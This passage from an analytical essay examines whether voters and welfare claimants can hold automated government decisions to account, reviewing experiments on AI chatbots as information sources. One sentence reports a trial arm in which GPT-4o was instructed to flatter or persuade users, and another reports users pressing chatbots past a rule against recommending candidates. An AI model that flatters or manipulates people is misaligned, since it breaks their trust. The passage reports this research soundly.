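Fire-alarm oversight works only if somebody responds to the alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that individual legislators sometimes have to intervene for the formal procedures to work. Persistent members of parliament did this in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Australian tribunal's ruling against income averaging also raised an alarm, but hardly anyone noticed it.

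A lack of complaints may mean that an agency treats people well, or that its clients have given up or don't know what it has done to them. If nobody reports a harm, citizens who scan the news won't learn about it.

### When errors cancel out, and when they don't

Elections might also produce good decisions without well-informed voters if chance errors cancel out, as they can in Martinelli's model. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved a simpler version, now called the jury theorem. If voters choose between two options and each is independently more likely to be right than wrong, by at least some fixed margin, the majority of a large enough electorate is almost certain to be right. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right nearly 98 per cent of the time.

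If 500 of these voters believe the same false story and all vote the wrong way, while the other 9,501 are still right 51 per cent of the time, the majority's chance of being right falls below 1 in 1,000. The other voters give the right option an expected lead of about 190 votes, far too few to offset the 500 votes against it.

In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels estimated how well voters' errors cancel out. Using surveys from six US presidential elections, he compared well-informed and poorly informed voters with similar backgrounds, then predicted how everyone would have voted if fully informed. The average individual's probability of supporting a given candidate differed from this prediction by about 10 percentage points. Many of these errors cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters,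 and Democrats almost 2 points better. Scott Althaus used a similar method on policy opinions and found that on some questions the majority would have changed sides if everyone had been fully informed.

Both researchers had to assume that poorly informed people, if they learned more, would think like well-informed people of the same age, income and so on. They might not, since people who follow politics closely also differ in ways that surveys don't measure. The exact figures are uncertain, but together with the Illinois welfare survey they make it hard to believe that errors cancel out.

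### How better-informed voters can end up worse off

Bartels asked how better-informed voters would choose between the same candidates, but politicians may behave differently if voters know more. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014), in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*, use a model to show that this change in behavior can leave voters worse off, even if they become informed without effort or expense.

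Suppose a mayor decides how strictly a city investigates benefit claims. On a scale of strictness, the voter prefers a policy of 0. A moderate mayor always chooses 0, while an extreme mayor prefers 0.8. The challenger is either a moderate or an extremist from the other side, who prefers −0.8. Half of all politicians are moderates, but the voter can't tell in advance which ones. Each person's loss from a policy is the square of its distance from the policy that person prefers. There are two terms with an election between them, and everyone gives the first term 80 per cent of the weight. Nobody faces re-election in the second term, so the winner chooses the policy he or she prefers.

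An informed voter sees the first-term policy and dismisses any mayor who chose something other than 0. An extreme mayor can therefore win re-election only by choosing 0, as a moderate would. That would lower his payoff by 0.8 × 0.8², or about 0.51, while losing office would lower it by only 0.32 on average, so he chooses 0.8 and is voted out.

An uninformed voter sees only how well off she is, which also depends on luck. Now a small compromise makes the mayor slightly more likely to win, so with these numbers he moves to about 0.69. The voter makes more mistakes at the election, re-electing about 41 per cent of extreme mayors and dismissing about 41 per cent of moderates. But she gains more from the milder policy in the first term than she loses from these mistakes.

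| What the voter sees | Average loss from first term | Average loss from second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.256 | 0.032 | 0.288 |
| Only how well off she is | 0.192 | 0.058 | 0.250 |
| Neither | 0.256 | 0.064 | 0.320 |

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the second term gets 30 per cent of the weight instead of 20, an extreme mayor facing an informed voter would rather imitate a moderate than lose office. The informed voter's total loss is then about 0.10, compared with 0.23 for the uninformed voter. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita argue that evidence about how much voters know can't show, by itself, how well a democracy works, not that voters should be ignorant.

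The last row of the table extends their example to a voter who can't feel the policy's effects. The mayor then has no reason to compromise, and the voter has no basis for dismissing him, so she does worse than in either of the other cases. Not knowing a policy's details is much less risky for voters than having no sign of its results.

### Someone has to produce the knowledge

Evidence from the US Congress suggests that a little more information improves representation. Snyder and Strömberg (2010), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, studied areas where newspapers covered the local member of Congress less for reasons unrelated to the member's behaviour. Voters there were less likely to recall their representative's name and less able to describe or rate them. The representatives also did less for their districts. They were less likely, for example, to appear as witnesses at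 congressional hearings.

*Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures* (Myers, 2025) used the same approach for state legislatures from 2000 to 2022. The approach relies on the haphazard overlap between newspaper markets and electoral districts. In one Wisconsin senate district, most people who buy a newspaper get a Minnesota paper. Few of that paper's readers live in the district, so it has little reason to cover the district's senator. In the district next door, most buy the *Eau Claire Leader-Telegram*, and more than half of its readers live there.

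Only 10 per cent of people in a 2018 survey could name their state legislator. A one-standard-deviation increase in the match between newspapers and districts raised that share by about 3 percentage points. It had no clear effect on whether people knew which party controlled Congress or the state legislature, so the better-matched districts probably didn't just have voters who were more interested in politics. Myers also found that legislators with more coverage sponsored more bills, missed fewer votes and stayed closer to the views of their district's median voter.

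Even after that increase, nearly nine in ten people couldn't name their legislator. This is good evidence that accountability doesn't require most citizens to be informed. Legislators may work harder when only a few more voters are watching, or they may worry about the journalists themselves.

But journalists have to be paid, and a newspaper can't charge everyone who benefits from its reporting, because people who never buy it still get a better legislator. Strömberg's *Media Coverage and Political Accountability* treats the resulting under-provision of news as a market failure that public broadcasting may correct. The problem is probably worse for AI-driven institutions, because investigations like the one in Rotterdam take so long.

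### What automation can hide

A claimant who is insulted by a caseworker knows that something is wrong and whom to complain about. If a hiring model marks women down, a rejected applicant sees only the rejection. She would need to compare her result with those of similar men to recognise the discrimination, and she doesn't have their records. An auditor might recognise it, but only with access to data on many applicants.

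Voters also need to know whom to blame. In Rotterdam, the consultancy, the civil servants and the council could each have blamed the others for the model's results. A city can make responsibility clearer by naming, for each system, one elected official who has to answer for it.

| Way of holding an institution to account | What it depends on | What could supply this for an automated decision |
|---|---|---|
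| Shortcuts | An endorser who knows the system and whose interests voters can judge | Independent auditors with access to the model and public funding records |
| Complaints | A person who can tell that the system has harmed her | A notice that a model was involved, and results for comparable people |
| Majority voting | Mistakes that don't all lean the same way | Several independent sources of information about the system |
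| Voting on results | Effects that voters can notice and trace to a politician | Published error rates and a named official in charge |

Complaints are likely to miss harms that are visible only in statistics, even when complaining is easy. Police patrols, in which overseers look for problems themselves, are better for finding these harms than fire alarms, which rely on people to complain. The Rotterdam audit was a police patrol, and random checks on a model's decisions would be another. Patrols cost more than waiting for complaints, but they don't rely on a claimant to discover a pattern that she can't see.

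### Giving a few citizens more influence

Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose a group of people, usually by lot, to hear evidence on a question and make recommendations. Because the group is small, each member has far more influence than a voter does.

Suppose an assembly of 100 people advises a city of 600,000 on its fraud model. A member might have a 1 in 100 chance of changing the recommendation, and the recommendation might have a 1 in 10 chance of changing the policy, so *p* is 1 in 1,000. With *q* at 0.1 and a personal stake of $10,000, 20 hours of study are worth $1 to her and cost her $500. But if the right policy is worth $100 to each resident and she values every resident's benefit as much as her own, the same study is worth $6,000 to her.

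The extra influence therefore gives public-spirited members a strong reason to learn, but doesn't give selfish members one. Assemblies often pay their members, bring experts to them and have them discuss the evidence with one another. If members learn a lot, these arrangements may explain it just as well as the increase in *p*.

Members of citizens' assemblies and similar forums seem to learn about the issues they discuss. In 2004, 160 randomly selected citizens of British Columbia spent most of a year studying voting systems and designing a new one for the province. Researchers who followed them found that they became well informed about a technical subject. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) reports that about 300 people who spent a weekend discussing crime in Britain answered more factual questions correctly afterwards. These gains are encouraging, but people who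 agree to give up a weekend may be keener to learn than those who decline.

People who don't take part in an assembly can also use its recommendation as a shortcut. In a 2005 referendum, 58 per cent of British Columbia's voters supported the assembly's proposal, just short of the 60 per cent it needed. Survey researchers found that people who knew about the assembly were more likely to support the proposal, even if they knew little about the voting system. But the shortcut works only if voters have heard of the assembly and trust it. Ontario held a similar assembly, and only 37 per cent of voters backed its proposal in 2007.

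Some assemblies have considered AI. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) describes two British juries of 18 people who met for five days to weigh accurate systems that couldn't explain their decisions against less accurate ones that could. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients, but valued explanations at least as highly for recruitment and criminal justice. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen citizens to make recommendations on AI policy.

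The British juries show that ordinary people can judge different uses of AI differently when they have time to think. The jurors' preference for accuracy can't be used to measure how much they learned, because it is neither right nor wrong. Researchers could measure learning by asking participants, before and after they deliberate, to predict how a real model would score invented claimants.

Organisers have a lot of influence over an assembly, since they choose the question and the experts, and a government can ignore recommendations it dislikes. Members also can't examine information that is withheld from them. In Rotterdam, they would have needed the model and the city's data to test how much a person's fluency in Dutch affected their score. A council could give an assembly the power to order such tests, and should probably also recruit extra welfare recipients, because a random draw of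 100 Rotterdam residents would include only about five of them.

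## Does using an AI assistant leave citizens better informed?

A citizens' assembly can inform perhaps a hundred people at a time. Anyone with a phone can ask an AI assistant, so assistants could inform far more people if they work. Researchers have tested whether they work by giving assistants to randomly chosen people, but these tests don't measure whether those people would have used one on their own.

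There is fairly good evidence that an AI assistant helps voters answer questions correctly while they are using it. There is little evidence so far that it helps them remember the answers later without it or judge policies better.

### A chatbot against the official voter guide

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot of the same name on Californians in October 2024, shortly before they voted on a long list of propositions. The state sends voters an official guide, which ran to 144 pages that year, with four or five pages on each proposition. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and looked up passages in the guide before answering, so both groups in the experiment had the same information.

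The researchers recruited 1,463 California voters online and assigned each to a proposition on the minimum wage, rent control, or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half saw the guide's text on the proposition, and half got BallotBot. Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. The answers to two basic questions were in the first page or two of the text, and the answers to three in-depth questions were further on. The researchers worded the questions so that people couldn't find the answers with a simple text search.

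| | Voter guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82% | 81% |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 76% | 89% |
| Time per basic question | 53 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Time per in-depth question | 68 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Confident but wrong on in-depth questions | 25% | 11% |
| Correct answers a week later, without the guide or BallotBot | 66% | 66% |
| Said they had voted on the proposition | 85% | 84% |

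BallotBot users gave 18 per cent more correct answers to in-depth questions. They did no better on basic questions and took slightly longer, probably because readers of the guide could see those answers near the top. The chatbot seems to have helped mainly by finding facts deep in a long document.

The 10 per cent time saving on in-depth questions is less certain. Ash and colleagues also analysed the times on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to a few very slow people. On that scale, the saving was only about 4 per cent and could have been due to chance.

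About 35 per cent of the messages to BallotBot were quiz questions that participants had pasted in. Someone who did this could pick the right answer from the reply without learning much about the proposition. The quiz therefore measured how well people could answer with a chatbot's help rather than how well they understood the proposition.

BallotBot roughly halved the rate of confident errors, from which Ash and colleagues also conclude that it made people better judges of their own performance. But the overall error rate on in-depth questions fell by about the same proportion, from 24 per cent to 11 per cent, so the drop in confident errors may simply reflect the drop in errors overall.

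### How much people wanted for one more question

The researchers also tried to measure how costly people found it to get information, which is *C* in Downs's calculation. They asked each participant how much they would want to be paid to answer one more question with the same tool. A computer then drew a random amount between nothing and $1. Participants who asked for more than this amount skipped the question, and the others were paid to answer it.

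Tasks of this kind normally pay participants the randomly drawn amount, so that nobody gains by exaggerating. Suppose a woman would answer for 30 cents but asks for 50. If the computer draws 40 cents, she misses a payment she would have accepted, and if it draws 60, she gets 60 whichever amount she asked for. Ash and colleagues, however, write that their participants received the amount they had asked for, which gives people a reason to ask for more than their true minimum. The bids are therefore better for comparing the two groups than for measuring the least each person would have accepted.

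BallotBot users and guide users both asked for about 45 cents on average. The researchers had told a random half of participants their quiz scores. In that half, BallotBot users who had known little about their proposition asked for 6 cents less than similar guide users, and those without a college education asked for 12 cents less. Among people who hadn't seen their scores, BallotBot made no clear difference to any group's bids.

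Ash and colleagues suggest that people need feedback before they realise how much the chatbot helps them. This is plausible, but the 12-cent result comes from only 123 people, and researchers who compare many subgroups are likely to find some differences by chance. A difference of a few cents also wouldn't change Downs's conclusion, because the average self-interested voter in the earlier example expected to gain less than two thousandths of a cent from 20 hours of study. Even a question that cost 30 cents instead of 45 would not be worth answering.

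Participants could also look up the answer to a question they had earlier said was important to their vote, though they were not paid to do so. BallotBot users spent 44 seconds on this and guide users 25, but about 73 per cent of each group said they found the answer. The chatbot may have made people more curious, or it may have taken them longer to get what they wanted. At the end, about 12 per cent of BallotBot users and 7 per cent of guide users clicked through to information on another proposition, which fits the curiosity explanation better.

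### Chatbots compared with search engines

People who don't use a chatbot may turn to a search engine rather than an official guide. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 2,858 people in the UK, 1,147 of whom took part in a comparison of chatbots with search engines. These participants rated how far they agreed with 16 statements, eight true and eight false, about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four subjects, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again.

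Among chatbot users, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale and agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. Among search users, the changes were 0.08 and 0.10. Chatbot users spent about 18 minutes on their research and search users about 20.

Luettgau and colleagues found almost no difference between chatbots and search after accounting for the subjects people hadn't researched. In their statistical model, research improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of search added 0.02. The plausible range for that added effect ran from −0.09 to 0.13, extending beyond the −0.05 to 0.05 that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The trial therefore didn't show that the two tools work equally well, since chatbots could still be noticeably better or worse.

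The other 1,711 participants used either an ordinary version of GPT-4o or one instructed to flatter or persuade, and the researchers found no difference in what they learned. The UK AI Security Institute cautions in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, its summary for general readers, that the trials covered one country, a few models and short sessions.

For *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative survey experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, randomly assigning Americans to use ChatGPT, Google or neither. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, but overall they did not do substantively better than Google users. Taylor and Richey report, however, that people who engaged directly with ChatGPT understood the content better than Google users, so the tools may have differed on some measures.

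ChatGPT appears to inform people when compared with no help, but it might seem to add little when compared with Google. The comparison with Google is the relevant one for people who would have searched the web anyway. Downs's argument predicts that most people would otherwise have looked up nothing, and for them the comparison with no help is fairer.

The same applies to BallotBot. Of the participants who had received the official guide, 54 per cent said they usually or always read it. The chatbot could help the rest more than the experiment suggests, if they used it. Comparisons with search are also getting harder to interpret, because many search engines now show AI-written summaries, as Luettgau and colleagues point out.

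### What people remember without the assistant

About a week after the first quiz, 1,169 of the BallotBot experiment's participants answered three more questions without the guide or the chatbot. Both groups got about 66 per cent right. The margin of error was roughly 3 percentage points, so BallotBot users had lost most or all of their 14-point lead on in-depth questions. Both groups may still have learned something the week before, but the experiment had no group without a source of information to compare them with.

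Participants could keep using their assigned source between the two quizzes, but only about 13 per cent did. Those who went back to BallotBot scored 9 percentage points higher than those who didn't. But they had chosen to go back, and they were older and much less likely to be Republican than the other BallotBot users, so they may have differed in other ways that helped them on the quiz.

Other researchers have asked whether a chatbot can teach people a lasting skill. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, showed people in the United States, India and Singapore real photographs with false captions. Some participants got links to sources, some read a fact-check, and some went through the evidence with a chatbot that asked them questions before giving a verdict. A control group got no fact-check. The analysis covered about 2,200 people.

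Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group was slightly better than the control group at telling true captions from false ones, by about 0.07 points on a five-point scale. The groups with links and written fact-checks showed no clear improvement, though all three groups were less willing to share false claims. A week later, the chatbot group had lost about 0.10 points relative to the control group, which erased the gain.

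Jaidka and colleagues think users trusted the chatbot's verdicts without learning how to check claims themselves. They also see signs that using the chatbot left people worse at the task, but the evidence is weak because the overall decline could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.09) and the pattern differed between the three countries. It seems safer to conclude that a small benefit disappeared.

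Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real and discussed their answers with an AI system. According to Jaidka and colleagues, participants were more accurate while they had the AI, but four weeks later, without it, they did worse than at the start. The study was small, so this result needs repeating.

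The BallotBot and false-caption experiments used models from 2024. Newer models would probably give more correct answers, but that wouldn't necessarily help people remember them. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), which analysed 397 political conversations with a chatbot, concluded that users' engagement mattered more for learning than the explanations they received, although engaged users may also be people who learn more easily.

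Forgetting what an assistant said may not matter much to someone who votes by post, because she can consult the assistant while she votes. It matters more when nobody has told the person that there is a question to ask. A claimant who remembers that some offices score people can ask whether her own office scored her, but one who has forgotten may never think to ask.

### Do people judge better?

In the second round of the BallotBot experiment, participants wrote a short explanation of how they planned to vote, and a language model rated their reasoning from 1 to 10. The guide group averaged just under 5, and BallotBot users did no better. People who had gone back to the guide during the week gave better reasons than other guide users, while going back to BallotBot made no clear difference. Again, though, these people had chosen to go back rather than being assigned to. Ash and colleagues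 suggest that chatbots may help voters answer questions about a policy without helping them argue for a decision.

After the election, BallotBot users were no more likely to say they had voted, though turnout was so high in both groups that it had little room to rise. The experiment found no clear effect on how people voted either, but its margins of error were 11 to 13 percentage points on each proposition, so it could have missed a large shift. Even if it had found one, researchers would need to compare votes with what people said they wanted, as Burnett and colleagues did for renewable energy, to tell whether people had voted better.

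*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026) tested people's reasoning with a more recent model, GPT-5 mini. The researchers asked 194 people to research a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, using either the chatbot or a search engine. Before and after, participants listed arguments for and against and explained their own position. The researchers expected chatbot users to list fewer new arguments and to reason less well, but found no significant difference in either. With about 97 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference. Many participants also probably knew the main arguments already because the topics were so familiar.

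According to Yu and colleagues, larger experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants in total, found that people developed shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from web searches. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a smaller effect would be hard to detect with 194 people, and someone can list as many arguments as before while understanding each less well.

The way people ask questions can also limit what they learn. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) found that people often search in ways that reflect their existing beliefs, and that tools designed to give the most relevant answer, including Google and ChatGPT, then reinforce those beliefs. Someone who asks why fraud models are unfair will get reasons why they are unfair. The study also found that changing the tool to give broader answers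 worked better than trying to change how people search.

### Uneven gains

Jaidka and Furniturewala, in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, studied 922 people in the United States and India who received political news from a GPT-4o search or Google News, either as a list or through a chatbot. Chatbot users gained 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations more knowledge than people who got a Google News list, whichever source the chatbot used. A GPT-4o list had no clear advantage over the Google News list, so the conversation seems to have mattered more than the source. These averages could hide differences in how much chatbots helped different people.

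With the GPT-4o chatbot, women gained about 0.6 standard deviations and men about 0.3, but these may be gains in how much people felt they knew. In their abstract, Jaidka and Furniturewala write that users "reported" higher gains, and Jaidka and colleagues later wrote that people perceived larger gains in what appears to be the same experiment. According to the abstract, GPT-4o users also became worse at telling true information from false, especially those who weren't men. A table in the supplement, read as labelled, instead shows the decline among men. The study therefore suggests that chatbots affect men and women differently, but it can't show who ends up better informed.

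Self-reported learning is a particularly poor measure for chatbots because people who like chatbots may overrate what they learned. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a chatbot version of a voting advice application, a tool that matches voters' views with parties' positions. Participants generally agreed that it had improved their understanding of politics. The odds of reporting a larger gain were more than twice as high for daily chatbot users as for people who rarely or never used one. Daily users may have been better at using the tool, or just more enthusiastic about it.

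### Nobody seems to have tested explanations of an agency's decision

All these experiments concern ballot measures, news or policy facts. There seems to be no published trial of whether an AI assistant helps people understand an automated decision about them or the algorithm an agency used to make it, although a limited search could have missed one.

The closest study is probably *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), which compared text, dialogue and interactive explanations of an employment agency's algorithm. Participants learned how the algorithm had placed a fictional jobseeker in the "medium" group and how an employee confirmed this. Judging that case from a flowchart the researchers had prepared is easier than making sense of a real letter about one's own benefits.

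People who deal with benefit offices want this kind of help. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), interview participants complained about bureaucratic language in decision letters and calculations they couldn't check. They imagined asking an AI model which rules applied to them, what had gone wrong with an application and how to appeal. The interviews don't show whether an assistant could provide this help.

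The BallotBot results may not carry over to such cases. California had already paid experts to write a neutral account of each proposition, and the chatbot only had to find the right passage. Even so, it answered about 11 per cent of messages by saying that the information wasn't available. Few agencies publish a comparable guide to their algorithms. In Rotterdam, an assistant could have explained a decision letter in plainer words, but while the city kept the model secret, the assistant couldn't have told a claimant what had raised her score.

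Researchers could test AI assistants by giving welfare claimants a decision letter that contains a mistake. They would randomly assign each claimant to get no help, an AI assistant or a call with a welfare adviser, then compare how many in each group found the mistake and wrote a successful challenge. A week later, they would give everyone a new letter with a similar mistake and no help, to see who could find it alone.

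## Do people use information when it becomes cheap?

Researchers in an experiment give people both an assistant and a question, but in ordinary life people must first decide that a question is worth asking. Suppose an assistant cuts the 20 hours of study in the earlier example to 12 minutes, and the cost from $500 to $5. The average self-interested voter could expect a return of less than two thousandths of a cent, so studying would still cost about 300,000 times what it returned. But the average altruistic voter could expect a return of $50, and so should now study.

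Cutting the price from $500 to $5 changes the decision only for altruists whose expected gain falls between those amounts, such as one in Colorado with an expected gain of $300. On the earlier estimates, fully altruistic voters in New Hampshire or Pennsylvania would have studied even at $500, and those in California or Oklahoma wouldn't study even at $5.

Making information easier to get should therefore lead some people who already care about the result to use it. It should lead others to use it only if asking takes almost no effort or is enjoyable in itself.

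### How many people ask chatbots about elections

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,273 US adults from 12 to 18 October, two to three weeks before the midterm elections. About half of adults use chatbots, but only 8 per cent of all adults, or roughly one in six chatbot users, were using them to find information about the elections. Most of this group wanted facts, such as where candidates stood on the issues (76 per cent) or whether something they had heard was accurate (71 per cent). Forty per cent wanted suggestions on how to vote, which is about 3 per cent of all adults. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys that put election use higher, at 10 to 15 per cent.

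In the UK, Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 eligible voters online just after the 2024 general election. In the previous four weeks, 13 per cent had asked a chatbot about current affairs or political issues. This question covered much more than the election, so the figure isn't comparable with Pew's. When the researchers asked the same people which sources they had used to find out about politics, 9 per cent named chatbots, compared with 54 per cent for television and 29 per cent for internet search. Since two similar questions to the same people gave figures four points apart, a difference of a few points between two surveys is weak evidence that use is rising or falling.

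The calculation predicts low use, but low use could also have other causes, such as distrust. In a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 1 per cent of people said they trusted chatbots' answers to political questions and 27 per cent said they trusted national news organisations, according to Mediafax's *Alegătorii din SUA apelează tot mai des la inteligența artificială*. Some caution is reasonable. MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) reports that the Brennan Center for Justice found at least one factual error in 32.5 per cent of the chatbot answers it checked. But 20 per cent of people in the consultants' survey said their use of AI had to do with politics, elections or voting, so evidently many people use chatbots for this without trusting them.

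AI companies have also discouraged some political questions. Before the 2024 US election, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) cites this statement but reports that chatbots usually gave a recommendation when pressed. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who had once received the reply "I can't help you with that" from ChatGPT. He tried again in 2026 and spent hours going through his ballot with it. Other people may have given up after the first refusal.

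For many voters, such as committed party supporters in a general election, a chatbot's answer would make no difference. Chatbots should be more useful in primaries and local races, where party labels help less. Two of the voters in NPR's report fit this pattern. A retired city council employee in Wisconsin used Gemini to compare two Democrats in a primary for governor, and a man in Nashville used chatbots to learn about local candidates but not those for the House or Senate. Two interviews can't establish how common this is, but researchers could survey people about which races they had looked up.

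Some people may be getting AI-written information without counting it as chatbot use. MundoNow reports figures from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, in which nearly 10 per cent of Americans said they got news from chatbots, but 60 per cent said they read AI-written summaries in search results. The 60 per cent figure covers summaries on any subject, so it doesn't show how much people learn about politics this way. Still, reading a summary that is already on the screen takes almost no extra effort, so even self-interested voters might take it in.

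### Cheaper news and cheaper entertainment

In the decades before chatbots, cable television and then the internet made information much easier to get. In *News vs. Entertainment*, Prior studied the effect by surveying 2,358 US residents in 2002 and most of them again a year later. He asked them to rank ten kinds of television programme. Five per cent liked news best, 3 per cent disliked it, and half were indifferent.

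Among people with neither cable nor home internet, those who liked news knew about as much about politics as those who didn't. Among people with both, Prior found that those who liked news most knew about 27 per cent more than those who disliked it, after allowing for what each person knew the year before. The gap between the most and least educated people was only about 9 per cent.

Prior's explanation is the decline in by-product information described earlier. Viewers decided to watch television and then chose a programme, so people who preferred comedies watched the early-evening news when the main channels showed nothing else. News later became easier to get, but so did entertainment, and cable let these viewers watch a comedy at six o'clock instead. This could also explain why average political knowledge hardly changed while information became so much easier to get, since gains among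 people who liked news would have offset losses among the rest.

The evidence is stronger for cable than for the internet. When Prior repeated the analysis with other surveys from 1996 and 2000, he again found an effect of cable on knowledge but not of the internet. Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen, in *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps*, call the general claim that media choice widens gaps in political knowledge disputed. If Prior is right, chatbots could widen those gaps further. A chatbot answers a question about the city budget as readily as one about a television series, and people who never ask about the budget won't hear about it by accident.

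### Free news that few students read

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) chose who got free information, which Prior could not do with cable. They recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing and gave a random selection of them 18 months' free use of a tool for bypassing China's internet censorship. The tool normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

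Even after six reminders, only 53 per cent of the students who received just the tool activated it. Missed messages alone don't explain this, because 86 per cent of the students who won a video-streaming account in the same way activated it within a week. Active users of the tool spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, more than half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and fewer than 5 per cent of them regularly read foreign news sites.

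Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters that introduced blocked news sites and explained that these often reported sensitive events differently from Chinese media. The newsletters had no visible effect. Over the next two months they sent four quizzes, whose answers were easy to find on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition, and paid $2.50 for each correct answer. Students began to read the site and kept reading it after the payments stopped. For the rest of the experiment, encouraged students who had activated the tool spent 4.4 minutes a week more on the site than students without encouragement, who averaged about one minute.

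The newsletters come close to the test of radical ignorance proposed earlier, because they told students where to find information without changing the reward for learning it. Hardly anyone looked, so not knowing about these sites wasn't the students' main problem. But payments of at most $10 had a lasting effect, so the students weren't permanently uninterested. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated how much they would learn. After the quizzes, students rated foreign news as more informative than before and were willing to pay about a third more for the tool. Habit may also have played a part.

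In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang concludes that "We need to tell people where to look." His own experiment suggests that this isn't enough, because the newsletters told students where to look, but the students didn't want the news until they had tried it.

The chance of casting a deciding vote can't explain the students' behavior, because they had no vote that could remove China's government. They may have valued the news for its own sake or for private decisions. Those who read it became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy and more likely to plan on graduate study abroad. An AI assistant's help with a benefit decision is also privately useful, so claimants might similarly undervalue it until they try it. A benefit office or charity could test this by paying some claimants a few dollars to ask an assistant one question about a decision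 letter, then checking months later whether they still use the assistant. But claimants may respond differently from students at elite universities.

The students who read the news passed on only some of what they learned. If a student knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. People who follow public affairs can save their friends some effort in this way, but Chen and Yang calculate that too few students were reading foreign news for this rate of sharing to inform the student population as a whole.

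### Why so many people use voting advice applications

Voting advice applications, which match voters with parties, have attracted far more people than chatbots have. *How Many People Use Voting Advice Applications?* (Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, 2026) collects survey results from 48 elections in 15 countries. In the most recent elections, the share of people who said they had used such a tool ranged from 20 per cent in Switzerland to 68 per cent in Finland, where turnout was 72.6 per cent. These countries probably aren't typical, because researchers tend to ask about the tools only where they are popular.

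The quick, personal result, which people can compare with their friends', is a better explanation for use on this scale than the chance of casting the deciding vote, which can't account for it. The tools are also more popular in countries with more parties, where choosing is harder and advice is probably more likely to change a vote. This may be another reason why few Americans ask chatbots about a contest between two familiar parties.

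Even so, the people who use these tools often need them least. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva estimate that people with a university-level education are about 20 percentage points more likely to use one than people with only primary schooling, and that high interest in politics adds about 15 points. A 60-year-old is about 20 points less likely to use one than a 30-year-old. The differences by age and interest have shrunk over two decades as use has spread, but they haven't disappeared.

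Atkinson and Saproza argue that chatbots could reach the people these tools miss, because they are part of apps people already use for other things. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy views of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election and asked it to recommend a party to each. For a slim majority, Gemini chose a party closer to their views on three issues than the one they had voted for. People with little education or interest in politics would have gained most from following its advice.

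But Gemini got these people's views from a survey, whereas real voters would have to consult it themselves. In Pew Research Center's survey, 11 per cent of adults under 50 were using chatbots for election information, compared with 4 per cent of older adults. Voting advice applications also attract more younger people than older ones. Comparing people with high and low political interest would better test Atkinson and Saproza's argument.

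### Information that nobody asked for

Some governments, including the Dutch, publish registers of the algorithms they use. A register lets people find out for free that a system exists, but a claimant still has to know about the register, think to check it and recognise which entry concerns her. If half of the Beijing students wouldn't spend a minute setting up a valuable free tool, few claimants are likely to do all this. Journalists, auditors and campaigners have more reason to. Visitor numbers would be a poor measure of a register's value, because one journalist's visit could lead to a story that thousands of people read.

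An assistant could also check the register without being asked. If a woman wanted help filling in a housing benefit form, it could add that the office uses a model to score claims and that she can ask whether a score affected hers. She would learn this while doing something else, as television viewers once learned from the evening news.

The ten seconds she would spend reading the line are worth about 7 cents at $25 an hour. That is more than 4,000 times what the average self-interested voter could expect to gain from 20 hours of study, so she would do better to skip the line if she were reading only as a voter. But she should read it as a claimant if it has even a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving her $1,000, because that chance is worth $1. People will probably read unrequested facts that bear on what they are doing. If the assistant kept adding general remarks about algorithms and democracy,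 she would soon learn to ignore them.

Someone would have to decide which facts the assistant raises, and each candidate has a drawback. An AI company may avoid subjects that embarrass its customers, which include governments. A benefit office that provides its own assistant has little reason to mention its model's errors. Legislators could require assistants to tell people about their rights, but a government could use the same power to promote its policies. Users could choose for themselves, but they can't ask for warnings about systems they have never heard of.

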